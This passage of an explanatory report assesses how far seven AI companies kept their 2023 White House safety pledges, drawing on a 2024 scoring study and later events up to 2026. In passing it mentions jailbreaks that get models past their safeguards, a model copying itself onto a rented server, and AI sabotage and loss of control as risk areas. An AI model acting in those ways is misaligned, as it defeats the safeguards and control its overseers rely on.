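In August, Warner wrote to all seven companies and to several that had not joined, including Apple, Midjourney and Stability AI. The Office of Senator Mark Warner's *Warner Calls on AI Companies to Ramp Up Safety & Security Measures* (2023) calls the pledges "an important improvement upon the status quo" but incomplete in scope and participation. Fist agreed that narrower systems needed rules but doubted that voluntary pledges could provide them. He thought it would be nearly impossible to get promises from all the relevant companies, because far more can build a specialized model than a frontier one.

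### Reactions from people worried about extreme risks

Some of the warmest reactions came from people who feared that AI could cause a catastrophe. In *Leading AI Companies Join White House's Voluntary Commitment to Enhance AI Safety*, the Center for AI Safety strongly supported the pledges, citing the tests for biological, cyber and self-replication dangers. It hoped that "binding and detailed commitments" would follow.

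Mowshowitz, who takes seriously the possibility that AI will kill everyone, called the agreement "excellent news". He judged six of the eight pledges very good. He disliked that the seventh emphasized bias and privacy without mentioning human extinction, and he dismissed the eighth, on society's greatest challenges, as mere talk. Someone who wanted AI development to slow down could object to the eighth more strongly, because it commits the companies to developing and deploying frontier systems. Mowshowitz wrote that the agreement was still far from limits on computing power or other measures that might be sufficient for survival.

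Bender objected to some of the same items that Mowshowitz had praised. Asking companies to watch for models that copy themselves did not sound like "grounded thinking about actual risks" to her. She suspected that it came from hype about language models as a step toward a machine that takes over the world. The red-teaming commitment lists both self-replication and bias as areas for "significant attention", so it covered both sides' concerns without settling which deserved more effort.

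### Whether the pledges would help or block regulation

Ee and O'Brien left open whether the commitments would be "a building block for or a blocker to regulation". The concern that they would block regulation rested mostly on experience. According to Axios' *Capitol Hill eyes AI commitments skeptically* (2023), technology companies had repeatedly responded to proposed laws with new promises, and the bills had died. Senator Amy Klobuchar had fought for the Honest Ads Act, a bill on disclosure in online political advertising, before social media platforms introduced their own transparency measures. She welcomed the AI pledges but said Congress still had to act, as did Senators Ed Markey and Richard Blumenthal.

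The economist Robin Hanson also expected the pledges to discourage further action, because they would satisfy the feeling that somebody had to do something. Mowshowitz disagreed, because he thought such an agreement showed that everyone was on board and made it easier to turn the pledges into law. Morar and Trivedi worried that toothless self-regulation would anger members of Congress and lead them to pass badly designed laws.

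Some critics feared that the pledges would become law in a form that suited the companies that signed them. Victor Menaldo, a political economist at the University of Washington, said that large companies could "kind of game it" while newcomers had no say. Nonnecke thought the companies wanted to help set the standards they would later have to meet. O'Brien and Miller reported worries that smaller developers could not afford to comply with the kinds of regulation under discussion, and Microsoft was already calling for licensing. The July scope clause would have spared most small companies, since few could build a model above the frontier, but lawmakers did not have to copy it.

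Axios thought a bipartisan bill would be extremely difficult to pass, even though most AI companies had accepted that some regulation was inevitable. Morar and Trivedi also warned that legislation might take a long time. The companies had said they intended to keep the pledges until similar rules took effect, so the pledges might remain voluntary for years.

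## How far the companies kept the pledges, July 2023 to December 2026

On 26 July 2023, five days after the White House event, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for research and shared standards on the safety of advanced AI. This fulfilled their pledge to set up or join a forum and carried out the plan in Microsoft's July paper. Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024, according to Wang and colleagues. Inflection had not joined by the end of 2024, but all seven companies belonged to the US AI Safety Institute Consortium, a much larger government-run group. The pledge is worded loosely enough that the consortium also counts as a forum.

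It is harder to tell what the Forum's members have told each other. Wang and colleagues used membership as the basis for crediting companies with sharing information about risks, and did not cite any specific finding that one company had passed to another.

### The September signatories and the new scope

Eight more companies signed in September 2023: Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI. Apple followed in July 2024. Most of these companies were not trying to build models better than GPT-4, so the July scope clause would have exempted nearly everything they made. The White House therefore wrote the September text to cover new models that were better than their maker's previous best, even if they were worse than GPT-4.

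The change made less difference to a company already at the frontier, because a cheaper or faster version of its best model was still out of scope, no matter how many people used it.

The White House also loosened the text in places. Companies now had to test for the five listed dangers only "where relevant to the model's capabilities and use case", which is sensible for an image generator but lets each company decide what is relevant. Red-teaming and information sharing became subject to privacy laws and "contractual obligations", so a company could cite a confidentiality agreement to avoid sharing a finding. The expiry clause stayed the same.

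The White House did not say whether the September text replaced the July one for the first seven companies. This ambiguity matters most for a company behind the frontier, such as Inflection.

### Promises that outsiders could check

Microsoft seems to have kept its promise to mark images. Wang and colleagues found that it attached provenance data to the output of its AI services, citing a Microsoft document from 2023, the year of the deadline. They also reported that it had a tool for inspecting that data. Microsoft published its first annual transparency report in May 2024, about ten months after promising one without setting a date.

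Google had promised watermarking "soon" and introduced its SynthID watermark in August 2023. SynthID later covered sound as well as images, and Google can use it to recognize content from its own models. OpenAI had announced no plan for its images in July, but it later joined C2PA and built a tool that estimates the likelihood that an image came from DALL-E 3. Amazon watermarked every image and video from its Nova models, and Meta added visible labels to realistic AI-generated images.

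Watermarking is therefore the area where the companies' practice changed most visibly after July 2023. But Wang and colleagues relied on the companies' own descriptions and did not test the watermarks, so a company could get a full score even if cropping an image removed its watermark.

### The first anniversary

In July 2024 Melissa Heikkilä of MIT Technology Review asked all seven companies what they had done about each commitment, and all but Inflection answered. She also asked outside researchers for comment. According to Wang and colleagues, she found evidence of technical work, such as red-teaming and watermarking, and of investment in safety research. She found less evidence of progress on information sharing, rewards for outsiders who report flaws, and public reporting.

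Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House* was more critical. Zach Stein-Perlman, an independent researcher who tracked the companies' safety work, said most of them were technically meeting most of the commitments, but often weakly. The bug bounties at Google, Microsoft and Meta left out jailbreaks, which are ways of getting a model to ignore its safeguards. Stein-Perlman thought such bounties still arguably complied because the commitment's wording was so vague. He thought OpenAI's program did not comply, since it excluded problems with the models themselves.

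Microsoft and Meta also did not appear to test whether their models could copy themselves, one of the five areas in the red-teaming commitment. Meta confirmed that it ran no specific test for this, but said it did test whether models could carry out cyberattacks on their own, which might be an early sign of the same ability. This is a reasonable partial defense, but a model that is poor at hacking could still copy itself onto a rented server.

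Transformer also cited a Washington Post report that OpenAI had rushed through its internal tests of GPT-4o in one week. A whistleblower told the Post that staff had planned the launch party before they knew whether the model was safe. The commitment does not specify how long testing should last, so OpenAI could have hurried without breaking it. Grant Fergusson of EPIC said the companies had "the trappings of really responsible AI development" without much of the follow-through.

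The companies reported that they were working to fulfill the pledges, while former employees and board members were warning lawmakers, according to Amy Miller's *We follow safety commitments, say US AI players. But is self-regulation enough?* (2024).

### What the companies could show by the end of 2024

Wang and colleagues made the most thorough check of the pledges. They divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each taken from the White House's wording, and applied them to all 16 signatories. A company scored a point for each indicator that its own public documents showed it had met. The researchers did not use news reports, leaks or outside tests, and they stopped collecting evidence on 31 December 2024.

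OpenAI scored highest, at 83.3%, followed by Anthropic at 80.0%, Google at 76.7% and Microsoft at 73.3%. Amazon and Meta each scored 66.7%, and Inflection scored 36.7%. The seven July companies averaged 69.0%, and the September group averaged 44.6%. Apple, which had signed only five months before the cutoff, scored 13.3%. The table shows the July companies' points under each commitment.

| Commitment (points available) | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google | Microsoft | Amazon | Meta | Inflection |
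| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Red-teaming (3) | 3 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Information sharing (4) | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| Security of model weights (3) | 2 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Bug bounties (2) | 2 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Watermarking and provenance (4) | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Public reports (7) | 5 | 7 | 6 | 5 | 6 | 5 | 3 |
| Research on societal risks (4) | 3 | 2 | 4 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
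| Society's challenges (3) | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| **Total (30)** | **25** | **24** | **23** | **22** | **20** | **20** | **11** |

**Red-teaming.** Only OpenAI and Anthropic could show that they had tested for every danger on the White House's list. Google's published tests did not cover the effects of connecting a model to other systems and tools. Microsoft had promised in July 2023 that at least one outside expert would test its own highly capable models, but Wang and colleagues could not establish that outsiders had tested any. They scored Microsoft on Phi-4, a small model that the promise may not have covered.

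Inflection had promised to "red-team everything" but scored nothing, because it gave too little detail about its tests.

**Sharing with governments.** OpenAI and Anthropic were also the only companies to score a point for giving governments non-public information. Both had signed agreements that let the US AI Safety Institute examine their models before and after release. Meta argued that it had met the information-sharing commitment by publishing material on its models' abilities and limits. Wang and colleagues reasonably rejected this, since public reporting is a separate commitment. Inflection had made the firmest promise in July, saying that it "will share" its key findings, but there was no public evidence that it had shared them with anyone.

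**Model weights.** Anthropic was the only company that mentioned a program to protect its models from insider threats. OpenAI and Microsoft described secure environments and access controls. Meta had written that it intended to detect insider threats but showed no evidence that it was doing so.

Wang and colleagues give two averages for this commitment across the 16 companies, 17% in their abstract and 22.9% in the body of the paper. Their tables show that the difference comes from Palantir, which received all three points by default because the researchers did not consider it a frontier model developer. Those points raise the companies' total from 8 of a possible 48 (17%) to 11 (22.9%). The lower figure is the better guide, since Palantir's points are not evidence of any security measure. The July signatories earned the other eight points and averaged 38%.

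The overall average has a smaller discrepancy. The abstract of Wang and colleagues' published version gives 54%, but the points in the full table add up to 53.3%.

Anthropic and Inflection got all four of their watermarking points by default because their main models did not generate sound or pictures. If the watermarking commitment is excluded, Anthropic's total falls from 80% to 77% and Inflection's from 37% to 27%.

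### What the scores can and cannot prove

A zero in this study means that the researchers found no adequate public evidence that a company kept a pledge. It does not prove that the company broke it, because only the model reports had to be public and companies have good reasons to keep some security measures secret. A zero for public reporting is stronger evidence of a broken pledge.

The scoring also required a lot of judgment. Two researchers scored every item separately and agreed on 363 of 480, or 75.6%, before the whole team settled the rest. Two people answering yes or no at random would agree about half the time, so 75.6% is decent but not impressive. Wang and colleagues blamed much of the disagreement on the vague wording of the commitments. A gap of one or two points, such as the one between OpenAI and Google, should not carry much weight.

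The bug bounty scores depended heavily on the scoring method. The commitment allowed either a new reward or an extension of an existing program. Wang and colleagues scored these as two separate indicators, so Google lost a point for extending its existing program instead of starting another, and Inflection lost one because it had no existing program to extend. All seven July companies had done at least one of the two, as the commitment required.

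But the researchers may have been too generous to OpenAI on the same subject. They gave it a point for including model issues in its bounty program, although Stein-Perlman said the program excluded them.

Wang and colleagues also scored each company's main model without checking whether it was powerful enough to fall under the July scope clause, and Phi-4 probably was not. Their study is therefore better evidence of which companies did what the pledges describe than of which companies broke them.

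The six members of the Frontier Model Forum had the six highest scores in the study. This is partly circular, because membership itself earned a company two points for information sharing. Without those points, though, Amazon and Meta would still have been ahead of IBM, the highest-scoring company outside the Forum. The study cannot show whether the pledges or the Forum caused the better practices. The companies with the most advanced models also had the most money and the most public attention, and several had been doing this work before July 2023.

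### Anthropic's website and Google's late report

In March 2025 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, noticed that Anthropic had removed the 2023 commitments from its website. Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, responded that the company still intended to honor them, according to People of Color in Tech's *Anthropic Quietly Removes Commitments To Tackle AI Bias And Discrimination From Website* (2025).

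An archived version of Anthropic's page on its voluntary commitments lists the White House pledges as the fourth of eight items. The page is dated November 2024 but describes the Anthropic Economic Index, which the company launched in February 2025, so Anthropic must have edited the page in or after that month. It is unclear whether this version came before or after the removal.

The removal made Anthropic's promise harder to find but did not change it, and Clark's answer is evidence against a deliberate withdrawal. Wang and colleagues had praised Anthropic for a page that matched its commitments to its actions, and recommended that other companies copy it. In the archived version of that page, however, the notes under each practice refer to other agreements, such as a G7 code of conduct, and never to the 2023 pledges.

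Google's lapse that spring was more serious. News outlets reported that it had released Gemini 2.5 Pro, then its most capable model, without the safety report the sixth commitment calls for. Google had labeled the release experimental, and it published a short model card some weeks later.

The commitment sets no deadline, so Google could argue that a late report was enough. But the companies had promised reports for "all new significant model public releases", and the public was already using Gemini 2.5 Pro, which was clearly more powerful than the models in the July scope clause. The missing report is stronger evidence against a signatory than most of the zeros that Wang and colleagues awarded, because Google had promised to publish one. Their scores do not reflect this because they had stopped collecting evidence three months earlier.

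### Whether the pledges still apply

California's SB 53 is the first law that could plausibly end the pledges under their expiry clause. It took effect in January 2026 and requires large AI developers to publish safety frameworks, protect whistleblowers and report serious incidents within 15 days, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026).

Anthropic described how it deals with the law on the July 2026 version of its commitments page. It published a Frontier Compliance Framework in December 2025 to meet the requirements of SB 53 and other rules. The framework covers:

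- cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats
- sabotage by AI systems, loss of control over them, and harmful manipulation
- the protection of model weights and the response to safety incidents

SB 53 overlaps a good deal with the commitments on red-teaming and security, but it leaves out bug bounties, watermarking, bias and discrimination, and the promise to use AI to address society's problems. It therefore does not seem to cover substantially the same issues as the eight pledges taken together.

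A company could make a better case by taking the pledges one at a time. It might argue, for example, that SB 53 has replaced the commitment on model weights but that the one on watermarking still applies. The expiry clause does not settle whether the commitments end together or separately.

New York's RAISE Act resembles the California law but gives companies only 72 hours to report a critical safety incident. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, so it could not have ended any pledge by December 2026. Once in effect, it will leave most of the same gaps. Rules on watermarking may come from other laws, and Anthropic wrote that it was preparing to comply with those that apply to it. Its AI model, Claude, can now speak its answers aloud, but the 2023 commitment exempts the default voices of AI assistants.

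Anthropic does not say on the page that SB 53 released it from the White House pledges. It still describes its Responsible Scaling Policy, the safety policy it first published in September 2023, as voluntary and as going beyond the law in places. It also reports practices that match several of the pledges, including outside testing, bug bounties and two-party control over access to its models. The notes under these practices do not mention the 2023 commitments, and neither did those in the archived version.

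It is less clear where the other six companies stand now. All six have published accounts of how they were meeting the pledges, but the dated ones that Wang and colleagues list are from 2023 and 2024. None appears to have announced that the pledges have expired or that SB 53 has replaced them. No one seems to have done a comparable check of all seven companies since the end of 2024, although each of the larger ones has released much more powerful models since then.
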